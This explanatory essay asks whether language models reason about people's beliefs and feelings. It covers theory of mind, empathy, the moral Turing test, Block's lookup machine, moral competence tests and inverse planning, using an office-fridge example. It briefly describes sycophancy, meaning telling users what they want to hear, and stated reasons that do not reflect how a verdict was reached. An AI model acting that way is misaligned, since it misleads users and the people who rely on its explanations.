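# Transparent and empathetic AI: what social reasoning requires beyond matching human judgements

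## What social reasoning, empathy and transparency mean for an AI system

Social reasoning means working out what other people believe, want and feel, and using that to predict what they will do or judge what they have done. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now answer social and moral questions fluently and often give the same answers as people. Readers also tend to find the models' replies warm. A 2026 review, *Speech-touch integration for affective human–robot interaction*, reports that in 13 of 15 healthcare comparisons, evaluators who did not know the source rated AI replies as more empathic than those of human practitioners. These findings do not settle whether the models reason about people, which is harder to test.

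Suppose Mara eats a box of noodles from the office fridge. The noodles belonged to a colleague, who now has no lunch. Her action and the missing lunch are the same whatever she believed, but how much she is to blame depends on that belief. If she thought the noodles were leftovers from that morning's catered meeting, put out for everyone, she made a mistake, maybe a careless one. If she had read the colleague's name on the lid, she knowingly took someone else's food.

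Anyone who puts this case to an AI system can ask about its verdict, its stated reasons and its mechanism. The verdict is the system's answer, such as "she is to blame". The stated reasons are whatever the system offers in support of a verdict, for instance that Mara thought the food was for everyone. The mechanism is the series of internal steps that caused the verdict. Ideally, the stated reasons would describe the mechanism, but they may not. A system might output "not really to blame" and cite Mara's belief when the word "leftovers" determined the verdict, perhaps because that word appears more often in stories about forgivable behaviour. A user would see the same output if Mara's belief had determined the verdict.

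### Theory of mind and the false-belief task

Judging Mara by her belief requires attributing a belief to her, an ability that psychologists call theory of mind. David Premack and Guy Woodruff coined the term in 1978 for the ability to predict, explain and interpret what agents do in terms of their mental states (Leslie, 1994).

The standard test of it is the false-belief task, and the best-known version uses two characters called Sally and Anne:

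1. Sally puts a marble in her basket, covers it and leaves.
2. While she is away, Anne moves the marble from the basket to a box.
3. Sally comes back, and the experimenter asks the child where Sally will look for her marble.

The right answer is the basket. Leslie (2000) points out that a correct prediction has to take two mental states into account: Sally wants the marble, and she believes it is where she left it. That belief is false, because Anne has moved the marble to the box. If nobody had moved it, a child could answer correctly just by reporting where it was. Now a child who does that will answer "the box", and to answer correctly, the child has to keep track of what Sally believes.

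Young children do get this wrong. Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner ran the original version in 1983, using a story about a boy called Maxi whose mother moves his chocolate to another cupboard while he is out. According to the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026), none of the three- to four-year-olds pointed to the right cupboard, compared with 57% of the four- to six-year-olds and 86% of the six- to nine-year-olds.

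Researchers can give a language model the same story and question as text. The result is harder to interpret than a child's, partly because the stories and their answers are widely available online and so probably in the training data. Van Duijn and colleagues also distinguish a model's answers from the processes that produce them. Some models answer false-belief questions much as people do, but nobody yet knows how far those processes overlap with human ones.

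In the forgivable version of the fridge case, Mara is in Sally's position because she wrongly believes that the noodles are for everyone. A system that judges her has to work out what she believed and then use that to decide how much blame she deserves.

### The parts of empathy

Suppose that the colleague, hungry and annoyed, types a complaint into a chatbot. For the chatbot, cognitive empathy would mean working out what he thinks and feels, for example that he minds the noodles less than the sense that nobody at work respects him. Affective empathy would mean feeling something in response to his annoyance, and empathic concern would mean being moved to care about his good. *Tool or Companion?*, a 2026 paper on psychological harm from conversational AI, draws the same distinctions. *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (Festor, Snels and Kleinberg, 2026) instead uses the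 labels cognitive, emotional and motivational empathy.

Van Duijn and colleagues adopt Frédérique de Vignemont and Tania Singer's definition of affective empathy, which requires that a feeling resemble another person's, that it arise from observing that person's state, and that the one who feels it be aware that the other person is its source. Without that awareness, there is only emotional contagion. For example, a mouse can catch the stress of a companion whose foot is stuck without registering where the stress comes from.

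Empathic concern is hard to infer from helping, because people can also help for selfish reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on empathy describes how the psychologist Daniel Batson tried to separate the motives. His participants watched another person receive electric shocks and could offer to take that person's place. Batson varied how much empathy they felt and how easily they could leave. Someone who only wants to stop feeling bad should leave when it is easy, yet participants with high empathy were still willing to help. Critics replied that an egoist might also stay, to avoid being troubled later by the memory. Robert Cialdini and colleagues suggested that a sense of oneness with the victim, rather than empathy, explained the helping. Even in humans, then, a single kind act is weak evidence of motive. Batson had to change the situation and see whether people still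 helped, and his interpretation of the results remains open to dispute.

Of these, cognitive empathy is the easiest for a system that only produces text to show in its behaviour, because the colleague can confirm whether the reply got his state of mind right, and a test with known answers can be marked. *Heartificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that large language models consistently outperformed people, including psychology students, on standardised tests of cognitive empathy, but scored significantly lower than people on affective empathy.

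Text cannot show affective empathy in the same way, because a reply can contain the usual signs of feeling without the system feeling anything. *The AI Side of the Human-AI Companion Relationship* (2026) argues that text carries more emotional information than people commonly assume, but a warm reply is still weak evidence that the system has affective empathy. A cold reply is also weak evidence that the system lacks it. The same paper describes how an operator can use a configuration file to forbid validating language and direct the system to move straight to the task. Such a file can suppress the expression of a capacity, but it cannot give the system a capacity it lacks.

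Some of the disagreement here is about definitions. *From Encoding to Generation* (2026) defines affective empathy as the capacity to generate a response that fits the state one perceives in the other person. A text-only system can meet that definition. Festor and colleagues use a definition in which the empathiser shares the emotion, and a system's text is not enough to show that it does this.

Empathic concern falls in between. The feeling of being moved is as hidden as any other feeling, but caring about someone's good should also affect conduct. The colleague would probably like to hear that Mara is a thief. A reply that serves him better might suggest asking her what happened before accusing her. One such reply proves little, as with Batson's helpers. The evidence would be stronger if the system kept resisting sycophancy, which is telling users what they want to hear at the expense of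 truth or of other people's interests.

Readers attribute concern to text much more freely than this. Festor and colleagues asked 641 people to rate relationship advice, written either by people or by GPT-4, on a five-point scale. The researchers had picked the pieces that earlier readers found most human. GPT-4's advice scored higher on cognitive empathy (4.08 against 3.56) and motivational empathy (4.23 against 3.92), with no reliable difference on emotional empathy. But the questions were about what the author "seems" to detect, experience or be motivated to do, so the scores measure an impression that a text can leave whatever produced it.

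Van Duijn and colleagues note that "is a language model empathetic?" can mean either "does it feel anything?" or "do users experience its replies as emotionally aware and supportive?" *From Encoding to Generation* raises the intermediate question of whether the model internally represents the user's emotional state and uses that representation in its reply, or produces the reply from the surface statistics of empathetic language. Researchers can investigate this without first settling whether the system feels anything.

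### How a language model is trained and answers

*Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) describes how a language model generates text. Software first cuts the input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words; "unhappiness" might become "un", "h" and "appiness". The network turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a long stack of layers. Each layer adjusts each token's numbers based on the tokens before it. The numbers for "bat" might at first reflect both the animal and the sports equipment, then lose the animal part if "baseball" appeared earlier. After the last layer, the network assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The system picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process, so it produces a paragraph about Mara one token at a time.

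The network's activations are the intermediate numbers it computes, which differ for every text. Its parameters are the settings that determine how it computes them, and they stay fixed after training.

Developers first train a language model to predict the next token in a text. An automatic procedure adjusts the model's billions of parameters to improve its predictions across an enormous collection of documents. No one writes rules about belief or blame into the model. Developers then fine-tune it on examples of instructions and good responses, and often on human feedback, where raters label outputs by how well they match the behaviour the developers want. Raters see the text but not the computation that produced it, so training on their feedback favours answers that look right to them.

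Some models get further training that makes them write out a passage of reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This improves performance on various tasks that involve logic. The chain of thought consists of output tokens, like the verdict and the explanation. If a model writes "she is not to blame" and only then adds a reason, the written reason cannot have caused the verdict, although the same consideration may already have influenced it through the activations. A chain of thought, by contrast, could affect the answer, because the network processes it while generating the answer. Whether it did in a particular case has to be tested by experiment.

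Engineers can build a language model without knowing what procedure it learns in training. Keller and Eisenmann explain this with a scheme from the vision scientist David Marr, who held that understanding an information-processing system requires knowing what problem it solves, what procedure it uses, and what physical machinery carries the procedure out. For a language model, the machinery and the arithmetic that turns input into output are well understood, and the training objective is known. The procedure that the trained network uses is still unexplained, and this is where the mechanism behind a verdict on Mara would be. Some critics infer from the objective that a system trained only to predict text cannot be doing anything as sophisticated as reasoning. Keller and Eisenmann reply that evolution's objectives are as simple as "stay alive" and "reproduce", yet creatures under that pressure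 came to defend territory and form social bonds. Their reply removes a reason for dismissing machine reasoning in advance, but it doesn't show that any particular verdict came from reasoning.

### Three senses of transparency

A system is transparent when people can inspect and check its reasons for a verdict. Ana Paiva, who researches artificial social intelligence, holds that current AI systems give an illusion of being social but lack basic social capabilities. She considers transparency about those capabilities essential because people are predisposed to apply social reasoning even where it doesn't belong. But people use the word "transparency" for quite different arrangements.

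The most familiar form of transparency is a readable explanation. When asked about Mara, the system adds to its verdict that she thought the box was a leftover. Such explanations are very easy to produce, and anyone can follow them. A reader can check whether the reason is a good one, but cannot tell from the explanation alone whether that reason influenced the verdict.

Designers can also make a system understandable by building it from parts with known meanings. One number might represent how likely it is that Mara believed the food was for everyone, another how hungry she was, and a rule would calculate a degree of blame from them. An inspector can look up the number for her belief, change it and see how the verdict changes. Models based on inverse planning take a similar approach, inferring beliefs and desires by working out which ones would have made the observed action sensible. Keller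 and Eisenmann report that some linguists and cognitive scientists reject the pursuit of ever larger networks and argue for smaller, more interpretable models instead. The drawback of building a system from such parts is that somebody has to choose them beforehand and translate a messy story about a fridge into them.

Researchers can also analyse an existing opaque network. Keller and Eisenmann describe how researchers traced the way the model Claude 3.5 Haiku named the capital of the state that Dallas is in. They found that the network first identified the state as Texas, then its capital as Austin. For Mara, the equivalent would be to find something in the activations that represents her belief, and to show that the verdict depends on it. This is much harder than tracing a fact about geography. In an earlier project, researchers used GPT-4 to write explanations for the individual neurons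 (the basic computing units) of the much smaller GPT-2. The explanations fitted well for more than 1,000 neurons but failed for the vast majority. Keller and Eisenmann conclude that current methods typically cover only a narrow subset of capabilities, prompts or neurons.

If a system gives the expected verdict on Mara, what would show that it reasoned about her, and what would it have to reveal for people to check? Philosophers use argument to distinguish acceptable outputs from moral competence, which is producing those outputs because of the morally relevant considerations. Modellers write out the inference from behaviour to mind as an explicit computation. Experimenters compare AI verdicts with human ones, then alter the scenario to see whether the AI's verdict changes when it should. Other studies assess the quality of the AI's stated reasons and test whether those reasons produced the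 verdict, while others examine the network's internals. Finally, some studies look at how people who receive AI empathy rate, choose and use it.

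## Why a correct social judgement does not show how it was reached

In 1950 Alan Turing proposed replacing the question "Can machines think?" with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser adapted the game to ethics in *Prolegomena to any future artificial moral agent* (2000). In their moral Turing test the conversation is about right and wrong, and a machine counts as a moral agent if the interrogator cannot tell its answers from a person's.

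Written out as an argument, the test looks like this:

1. Interrogators cannot tell the machine's moral answers from a person's.
2. Such answers are the main evidence anyone has that other people are moral agents.
3. The same evidence should count for as much when it comes from a machine.
4. So the machine is a moral agent.

Step 1 depends on interrogators, who are easy to fool. *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (Ned Block, 1981) describes ELIZA, a program of about two hundred lines that Joseph Weizenbaum wrote to imitate a psychiatrist. The program looked for keywords and ranked them. "My father is afraid of everybody" got a stock reply about fathers because "father" ranked above "everybody". Weizenbaum's secretary still asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it privately.

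A deeper problem with step 3 is that the same answer about Mara is weaker evidence of reasoning when it comes from a language model than when it comes from one of her colleagues. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) notes that Descartes treated the apt use of words, across endlessly varied circumstances, as evidence of reason. This worked well enough while machines couldn't keep up a varied conversation. But a language model was trained on an enormous amount of human moral discussion, so it is likely to produce a human-sounding answer about Mara whether or not it reasons about her.

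In *Against the moral Turing test*, Arnold and Scheutz (2016) object to imitation as a standard. A machine can pass by deception or with poor reasoning, since people often reason poorly about ethics, and a machine capable of better answers might have to hold them back to seem human. Allen and his co-authors had themselves sketched a comparative version, in which a judge reads descriptions of what a person and a machine did and decides which acted less morally. In this version the machine no longer has to seem human, but the judge still sees only its conduct.

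Arnold and Scheutz propose verification instead. Designers would make the system represent explicitly the norms behind its decisions, so that inspectors could check how it reasons. In Mara's case, an inspector might find a norm against taking other people's food, an allowance for honest mistakes, and a record of how the system applied them. This is a sensible standard for accountability. If a care robot refuses a patient a second dose of a drug, the family needs to know which rule it followed. But verification is too strict as a test of competence. A language model would fail whatever it had learned, because nobody writes explicit norms into its workings. People would fail too, because nobody can inspect their norms directly.

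The moral Turing test still has defenders. Bohn argued for it in *The Moral Turing Test* and defended it again in a 2025 reply.

### Block's lookup machine

A defender of the test might ask for better interrogators. Block's argument works even if they are perfect. He grants that someone could define exactly what makes a reply sensible, and then considers the view that intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone types. Against this view he describes a machine:

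1. Programmers list every conversation that people could type in an hour in which one side's replies are all sensible. The list is huge but finite, because there are only so many strings of words that anyone can type in that time.
2. The interrogator types a sentence. The machine finds the conversations on its list that begin with that sentence, picks one at random and types out the next line.
3. The interrogator answers. The machine finds the conversations that begin with all three lines, picks one, types out the fourth, and so on.

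This machine would respond to the story of Mara and the leftovers by saying that she made an honest mistake. It would change its verdict if asked "what if she had read the name on the lid?", because the programmers wrote a reply to that question too. It only matches strings. Block concludes that it "has the intelligence of a toaster", and that any intelligence it seems to show is the programmers'. So the capacity to reply sensibly is not enough for intelligence, which depends partly on the processing that produces the replies. Block calls this view psychologism.

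The argument's two premises are that the machine can reply sensibly to anything and that it is not intelligent. The first is true by construction. Block supports the second with the example of a man called Jones, who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves in his game against the other. Jones's games are brilliant, but they don't show how well he plays chess.

McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, argues against the second premise. He supposes that cognitive science one day produces a working computational model of a mind. A programmer could then apply automatic rules that replace the program's calculations with stored results, step by step, until only a gigantic table remains. Nobody would have thought up the replies in advance. McDermott holds that anyone who grants mental states to the original program should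 also grant them to the table, since the table is only an optimised version of that program.

McDermott defends the table by explaining where it came from, which weakens Block's comparison with a toaster. But an interrogator could never learn the table's origin from its replies, so the defence doesn't help anyone who wants to infer a mechanism from a judgement. *Behaviorism and psychologism* objects to Block on different grounds, locating the machine's failing in its linguistic behaviour, not in its internal processes. If that is right, a good enough examination of behaviour might expose the machine.

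### Systems too small to store every answer

Block's machine could not physically exist. He starts from an estimate of 10³⁰ grammatical English sentences of twenty words, and supposes that 10¹⁵ of them make sense. An hour's conversation takes about a hundred sentences, so there are (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰, or 10¹⁵⁰⁰, possible conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe. Block does not think this matters, because he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is, and a counterexample to such a claim only has to be logically possible.

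McDermott reports that Jack Copeland and Diane Proudfoot read Turing as claiming only that, in the real world, a machine that does well in the game thinks. A table that could not exist in the real world is not a counterexample to that claim. McDermott also describes Dowe and Hajek's proposal that a candidate should be required to be of reasonable size, so that it has to compress information about the world instead of listing it.

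Language models meet that requirement. Even a trillion parameters are too few to store a ready-made reply to every possible conversation. Unlike Block's machine, a language model has to build its replies from parts that it reuses across many different texts. The lookup argument alone therefore can't show that a language model lacks social reasoning.

But a system far too small to memorise every conversation may still be able to memorise an exam. MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence*, an overview of research on the subject, describes one dataset of 1,367 moral scenarios. Storing that many verdicts would take almost no memory. The reusable parts could also be shallow. Block himself suggests a hybrid that combines a modest number of stored conversations with a bag of tricks like Weizenbaum's. A rule that lowers blame whenever the word "leftovers" appears takes very little memory, applies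 to an unlimited number of stories, and will get many of them right.

Someone might amend the definition, so that intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly without storing or searching a combinatorial explosion of cases. Block answers that this concedes his main point, because it puts a condition on the internal processing. He also doubts that the condition is enough. He imagines a computer that predicts what a person would type by calculating the path of every particle in that person's body. The computer meets the condition, but Block thinks it would be computing trajectories, not thinking. This example is less convincing than the first, since the simulation would have to reproduce everything that goes on in the person's brain, and many functionalists would say that this includes the thinking.

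### Moral performance and moral competence

Haas and colleagues, from Google DeepMind and several universities, applied a related distinction to language models in *Nature* in 2026. According to UAB Reporter (2026), published by the university of co-author Joshua May, a philosopher, they contrast moral competence with moral performance, which requires only appropriate outputs, whatever the reasons behind them. May says that "you can perform well but not understand."

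They start by observing that most tests score outputs. A system can produce acceptable outputs without responding to the considerations that make them acceptable, so a high score doesn't establish competence. They think competence matters in practice, for instance when deciding whether to let an AI system allocate organ transplants, because it is likely to be the best evidence that a system will perform reliably at scale. This is a prediction and doesn't follow logically, since competent people make mistakes and an imitation with wide enough coverage might make fewer. The prediction is most plausible for situations that nobody has tested, because an imitation has no examples of them to copy.

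The first difficulty Haas and colleagues raise is the facsimile problem. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) summarises it as the possibility that a model imitates the surface of moral reasoning without having stable commitments. Models have been trained on the standard test questions and the published commentary on them, so Haas and colleagues want adversarial tests with new questions whose expected answers a model cannot guess.

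*Moral evaluations*, a lecture by Moore and Gottlieb on how to test for moral agency, gives a case in two versions. A husband is infertile, and his father agrees to help the couple have a child. In one version, the father insists on sleeping with the wife and asks her to hide it from her husband. In the other, he donates sperm through a licensed clinic, with everyone informed and consenting. In both versions, the husband will be half-brother to the child he raises. A system that reacts only to the family relationships, perhaps because they resemble those in stories about incest, will judge both versions wrong. A system that responds to deception and consent will judge them differently, even if it still finds some fault with the second.

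Expected verdicts on adversarial stories can be much stronger evidence of reasoning than expected verdicts on familiar ones. Suppose, using invented figures, that a system that reasons about people gives the expected verdict 95% of the time on both kinds of story, while a system that matches words does so 90% of the time on familiar stories but only 20% of the time on adversarial ones. One expected verdict on a familiar story multiplies the odds that the system reasons by 95/90, or about 1.06, and ten independent ones multiply the odds by about 1.7. Three independent expected verdicts on adversarial stories multiply them by more than 100.

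The next difficulty is moral multidimensionality, meaning that what is right depends on many features of the context at once. Lying to a spouse is usually wrong, but usually not when it protects a surprise party. The day of the week makes no difference. A competent system therefore has to tell relevant features from irrelevant ones. UAB Reporter describes the authors' plan to substitute a range of both into each question. Such tests are confirmatory as well as adversarial, because they look for positive evidence that the verdict follows the relevant considerations and also try to make the system fail. According to Tech Edition's *Google proposes a new method to test whether AI understands ethics*, the authors acknowledge that these tests will be difficult to build.

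Evaluators need both tests. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) concentrates on one of them, checking whether the moral features a model identifies in a story stay the same under changes that should not matter morally. This avoids marking each answer as right or wrong, and avoids using another language model as the judge, whose own moral sensitivity would first need testing. Stability alone is easy to achieve, though, since a system that blamed Mara in every version of the story would be perfectly stable.

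Pluralism also makes it harder to decide which changes should matter, because morality and the relevance of particular facts vary across cultures and domains. In a household where everyone shares the food in the fridge, a name on a lid might mean little. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar (2026), in *Beyond Verdicts*, point to philosophical arguments that reasonable disagreement rules out a definitive moral ground truth, and they recommend assessing whether answers are reasonable and consistent. Haas and colleagues suggest that developing culturally specific tests may require a global initiative. Neither proposal settles who decides what counts as reasonable when people within a culture disagree.

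*Position* (2026) adds that most evaluations test what a model values but not whether it can work out what those values require. A model might fully value honesty and respect for property and still fail to see that Mara, once she learns of her mistake, should probably admit it and replace the lunch.

All these tests examine only a system's inputs and outputs. By changing one fact and checking whether the judgement changes, an evaluator can learn that the fact has a causal effect on the judgement, but not how the system gets from one to the other. May thinks that current AI systems lack moral competence and that future ones might have it.

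### Could the right responses be the competence?

Some philosophers would say there is nothing to look for beyond behaviour. Block quotes Michael Dummett, who held that if a robot behaved in all the ways essential to a speaker of a language, people would have as much right to credit it with implicit knowledge of the language's theory of meaning as they have with a human speaker, however different its internal mechanisms were. McDermott cites a textbook that uses "input-output functionalism" to mean the thesis that anything with the right inputs and outputs has a mind. Functionalists more generally define mental states by their causal roles, including their effects on one another, so many of them would also want to examine a system's internal workings.

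There is a strong case for the input-output view. A competence is an ability, and people normally judge abilities by what someone would do across a range of cases. A child who gets the right answer to any long division, including ones she has never seen, can do long division. Suppose a system excuses Mara when she is honestly mistaken and blames her when she knew, however the story is worded. It adjusts its judgement when the story adds that she was diabetic and close to fainting, or that the colleague had told everyone to help themselves. It does this for thousands of new cases and also correctly predicts what the people in them will do next. Anyone who says that this system still doesn't judge Mara by her belief has to explain what is missing. Block's table can't explain the system's success, because nothing of realistic size could store all those answers. The system must be using some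 structure in the cases, and much of that structure consists of what people believe and want.

Some definitions of competence don't mention reasons. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues define moral competence as the ability to act in accordance with moral principles, which is closer to what a functionalist would accept.

If evaluators could observe every possible response, the functionalist position might settle the question, but in practice they observe only a sample. A system that tracks Mara's belief and one that reacts to the word "leftovers" give the same answers on both versions of the fridge story so far. Their answers would differ if Mara read the name on the lid and knowingly ate her colleague's leftovers, or if she honestly mistook the box for a free sample. For any finite set of cases, some rule fits all of them and fails on the next one. Testing more cases, and more varied ones, leaves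 fewer such rules and makes the remaining ones less plausible. The functionalist position is therefore a good argument for testing widely, but it doesn't justify inferring competence from a high score on a narrow test.

Even if everyone agrees to call a system competent because it judges correctly in 99 cases out of 100, there is still a practical need for transparency. A patient whom the system has moved down a transplant list needs to know whether it judged her case wrongly. The system's overall accuracy doesn't show this, so someone has to check what produced the verdict in her case.

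### Mechanisms unlike the human one

We can take a system's internal processing into account without requiring it to work like a brain. Block imagines Martians who trade with humans, write for human journals and make films that humans enjoy. Psychologists then discover that Martian minds work very differently from human ones. He compares the difference to a choice between two engineering designs. One machine might draw inferences directly from English sentences, while another might first translate them into an artificial language whose grammar displays their logical form, which simplifies the inference rules but adds the work of translation. Block says it would be "crude human chauvinism" to deny the Martians intelligence because of such a difference. Psychologism rules out some ways of producing behaviour, such as the lookup table, but leaves many others open.

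In social reasoning too, a system could work out what Mara believed by a method no human uses and still be judging her by her belief. In Moore and Gottlieb's lecture, one student suggests that language models might have their own "alien category of morality". Another wonders whether people could prove their own competence by the standard researchers set for language models, which is a fair question given how often people rationalise. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* proposes measuring competence through structural conditions instead of a human baseline.

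MINT Lab judges that current models have learned the outputs of moral reasoning without the processes that generate them in humans, and it leaves open whether this is a competence worth having. The lack of human processes is not a decisive objection in itself. A stronger objection is that, according to MINT Lab, the models cannot reliably carry a moral principle from one context to another, which would be a defect even in a reasoner that did not think like a human.

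An unfamiliar mechanism makes a system harder to predict. If a colleague judges Mara sensibly, most people would expect him to be sensible about a borrowed umbrella too, because they know roughly how human judgement works and where it fails. They don't know this about language models. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' moral answers were highly sensitive to changes as small as relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)", which few people would think to test in a human judge.

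### Four claims about a system that gives the right verdict

Someone who says that an AI system can reason about people may be making any of four claims, each committing them to more than the last about how the system reached its judgement.

The weakest claim is that the system gives the same verdicts as people, excusing or blaming Mara when most people would. Block's lookup machine would satisfy this claim completely, and a rule about the word "leftovers" would satisfy it on some sets of stories. Agreement doesn't guarantee that the verdicts are good, since most people may be wrong.

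A stronger claim is that the system is sensitive to the right reasons, meaning that its verdict changes when Mara's belief changes but stays the same when the noodles become soup or the story moves to a Tuesday. Haas and colleagues' tests could establish this part of moral competence. Such a system need not agree with the majority. It might hold people to a high standard of care and blame Mara a little for an honest mistake, but much more if she had known.

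A further claim is that the system has a unified model of minds, meaning that it forms one representation of what Mara believes and wants and uses it for every question about her: whether she is to blame, whether she will hide the empty box, and why she looks puzzled when an angry email arrives. A system without such a model could use one learned shortcut to take account of her belief when judging blame, and another when predicting her next move. It might then call her innocently mistaken but predict that she will hide the evidence. MINT Lab reports a similar disunity in moral values. GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 each answered consistently within a questionnaire about abstract values and within a set of concrete cases, but their answers to one explained only 1% to 10% of the variation in their answers to the other, compared with 17% to 38% for people. Those are old models, and the result concerns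 values rather than beliefs, but it shows that a system can look coherent within each test without being coherent across them.

The strongest claim is that the system has a human-like mechanism, meaning that it goes through roughly the same steps as a person who judges Mara. To support this claim, researchers would need to know what those steps are in both people and the machine. A system with such a mechanism might still reach verdicts that most people reject, since people who share a mechanism often disagree about blame. Social reasoning also does not require a human-like mechanism. Block's Martians could be sensitive to the right reasons and have a unified model of minds without going through the same steps as people.

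## Models that spell out how minds are inferred from behaviour

Some cognitive scientists start by writing out a complete procedure for inferring what someone believed and wanted from what she did. They then run it on a computer and compare the results with human judgements. The best-known procedure is inverse planning, which Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) proposed in *Action understanding as inverse planning* as an account of how people understand actions. Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017) then built a version that jointly infers what a person wants, believes and has seen, in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*.

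### From mind to action and back

Their main example is a hungry student looking for lunch. Three food trucks (Korean, Lebanese and Mexican) sometimes come to campus, which has only two parking spots for them. The student can see the Korean truck in the near spot from his office door, but a building hides the far spot. He walks past the Korean truck and around the building, sees the Lebanese truck, and goes back to the Korean one. People who watch this conclude that he wanted Mexican food and had expected to find it round the corner. A rule such as "people want what they walk towards" can't produce that answer, because the Mexican truck isn't there.

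To reach it, the model first needs an account of how a mind produces actions, called a forward model:

1. The student sees whatever is in his line of sight.
2. He starts with some idea of which truck is in the far spot and revises it in light of what he sees.
3. Each truck has a utility for him, a number for how much he would like to eat there, and each step he walks costs a little. He tends to choose the action with the highest expected utility, given his beliefs.

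Here "tends to" means that the probability of an action is proportional to exp(β × expected utility), where β measures how reliably the student picks the best option. If β is large, he almost always picks it, and if β is zero, he chooses at random.

Bayes' rule then runs the forward model backwards:

P(mental state | action) ∝ P(action | mental state) × P(mental state)

The left side is the probability of a mental state given the observed action. On the right, the first term comes from the forward model, and the second is how plausible the mental state was beforehand. The sign ∝ means "proportional to". The program calculates the right side for many combinations of belief and desire, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. A student who liked Korean food best would rarely have walked past the truck, and one who liked Lebanese food best would have stayed when he found it. Most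 of the probability therefore goes to combinations in which the student preferred Mexican food and thought it might be there.

### The calculation for Mara

The fridge case is small enough to work out by hand. Suppose an observer starts with no idea whether Mara thought the noodles were for everyone, then learns that she ate them, and later that she hid the empty box. The starting probabilities and the chances of each action are invented.

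| | She thought they were for everyone | She knew they were someone else's |
|---|---|---|
| Probability beforehand | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Chance of eating them | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Product | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| Probability after she eats them | 0.89 | 0.11 |
| Chance of hiding the box | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| Product | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Probability after she hides the box | 0.44 | 0.56 |

When she eats the noodles, an honest mistake looks likely, because people seldom take food they know belongs to someone else. When she then hides the box, it becomes slightly more likely than not that she knew the noodles weren't hers.

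In a full model, the forward model would calculate the 0.8 and the 0.1. Suppose lunch is worth 1.4 units to Mara, knowingly taking someone's food subtracts 3.6 units, leaving the box alone is worth nothing, and β is 1. If she thinks the noodles are for everyone, eating them is worth 1.4, and she eats them with probability 1/(1 + e^−1.4), or about 0.8. If she knows they are someone else's, eating them is worth 1.4 − 3.6 = −2.2, and the probability falls to about 0.1.

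Now suppose she skipped breakfast, so lunch is worth 4 units to her. Her chance of eating the noodles rises to 0.98 if she thought they were for everyone and 0.60 if she didn't. Her eating them then raises the probability that she thought they were for everyone to only 0.62, rather than 0.89. A very hungry person might have eaten them under either belief, so eating them is weaker evidence of what she believed. This is why the model has to infer beliefs and desires together.

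Anyone can inspect these numbers and dispute them. A colleague might object that everyone in this office puts rubbish out of sight, so even an innocent Mara would hide the box three times in ten rather than one time in twenty. Replacing 0.05 with 0.3 raises the final probability of an honest mistake from 0.44 to 0.83. Someone else might object to the model's structure, which assumes that whether she hides the box depends only on what she believed when she ate. If her colleague's angry email arrived before she hid the box, she might have hidden it out of embarrassment over an honest mistake, and the model would need another variable for what she had learned by then.

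A language model can also give such probabilities, and researchers can test whether they are consistent with Bayes' rule. But these probabilities, like the language model's stated reasons, may not be what produced its judgement, whereas the explicit model calculates its result from its probabilities.

### How closely inverse planning matches people

Baker and colleagues showed 16 people short animations of walks like the student's. The participants rated how much the student liked each truck and what he had originally believed was in the far spot. Across 73 scenarios, the model's predictions correlated with the average ratings at 0.91 for desires and 0.78 for beliefs, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

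The researchers also tested versions of the model with parts removed. A version that assumed the student always knew where the trucks were could not predict people's ratings of his beliefs (a correlation of −0.02), and one that assumed walking took him no effort did little better (0.10).

A stronger rival model had no mental states and predicted people's ratings directly from features of the student's movement, such as heading towards a particular spot. It did worse than inverse planning on desires, at 0.62, but matched it on beliefs, at 0.77. The belief ratings alone therefore can't show whether people reason about the student's mind or react to how he moves.

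A second experiment separated the two explanations better. In it, 176 people saw the path of someone searching for his favourite food cart, but not the carts. They knew which food he preferred and had to infer each cart's location from his path. Inverse planning's predictions correlated with their answers at 0.91, compared with 0.61 for the movement rule, even after the researchers had refitted the rule to the new task.

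These are good fits to what people infer, but even a close match between inverse planning and human judgement doesn't establish that the model takes the same steps as a person. Baker and colleagues say this explicitly. Their program weighs every combination of belief and desire at once, whereas a person might guess the desire first, use it to estimate the belief, and then go back and revise the desire.

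### From inferred goals to predicted emotions

Inverse planning can also help predict what people will feel. In *Emotion prediction as computation over a generative theory of mind*, Houlihan, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2023) used "Split or Steal", a game from a British television show. Two players promise to share a pot of money, then each secretly chooses to split or steal. If both split, each gets half. If only one steals, that player takes everything, and if both steal, neither gets anything.

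People who know only the choices and the size of the pot make quite detailed predictions about the players' feelings. They expect a player who split and was robbed to feel envy and contempt, and one who stole from a trusting opponent to feel guilt. The model makes such predictions in three stages:

1. From the player's choice, it infers how much he cares about money, about ending up with less or more than the other player, and about what the audience will think of him. It also infers what he expected his opponent to do.
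2. It compares the outcome with those desires and expectations. Did he get what he wanted? Was it what he expected? What would have happened if either player had chosen differently? Psychologists call such evaluations appraisals.
3. It converts the appraisals into intensities for 20 emotions, using weights learned from human predictions.

Because each appraisal has a meaning, researchers can interpret the model's weights. For example, predicted gratitude rises when the opponent could have taken the player's money and chose not to. A model like this would predict different reactions from Mara to the angry email depending on what she had believed. If she thought the noodles were for everyone, the email would contradict her expectations and probably surprise and embarrass her. If she knew whose they were, it might make her feel guilty but shouldn't surprise her much.

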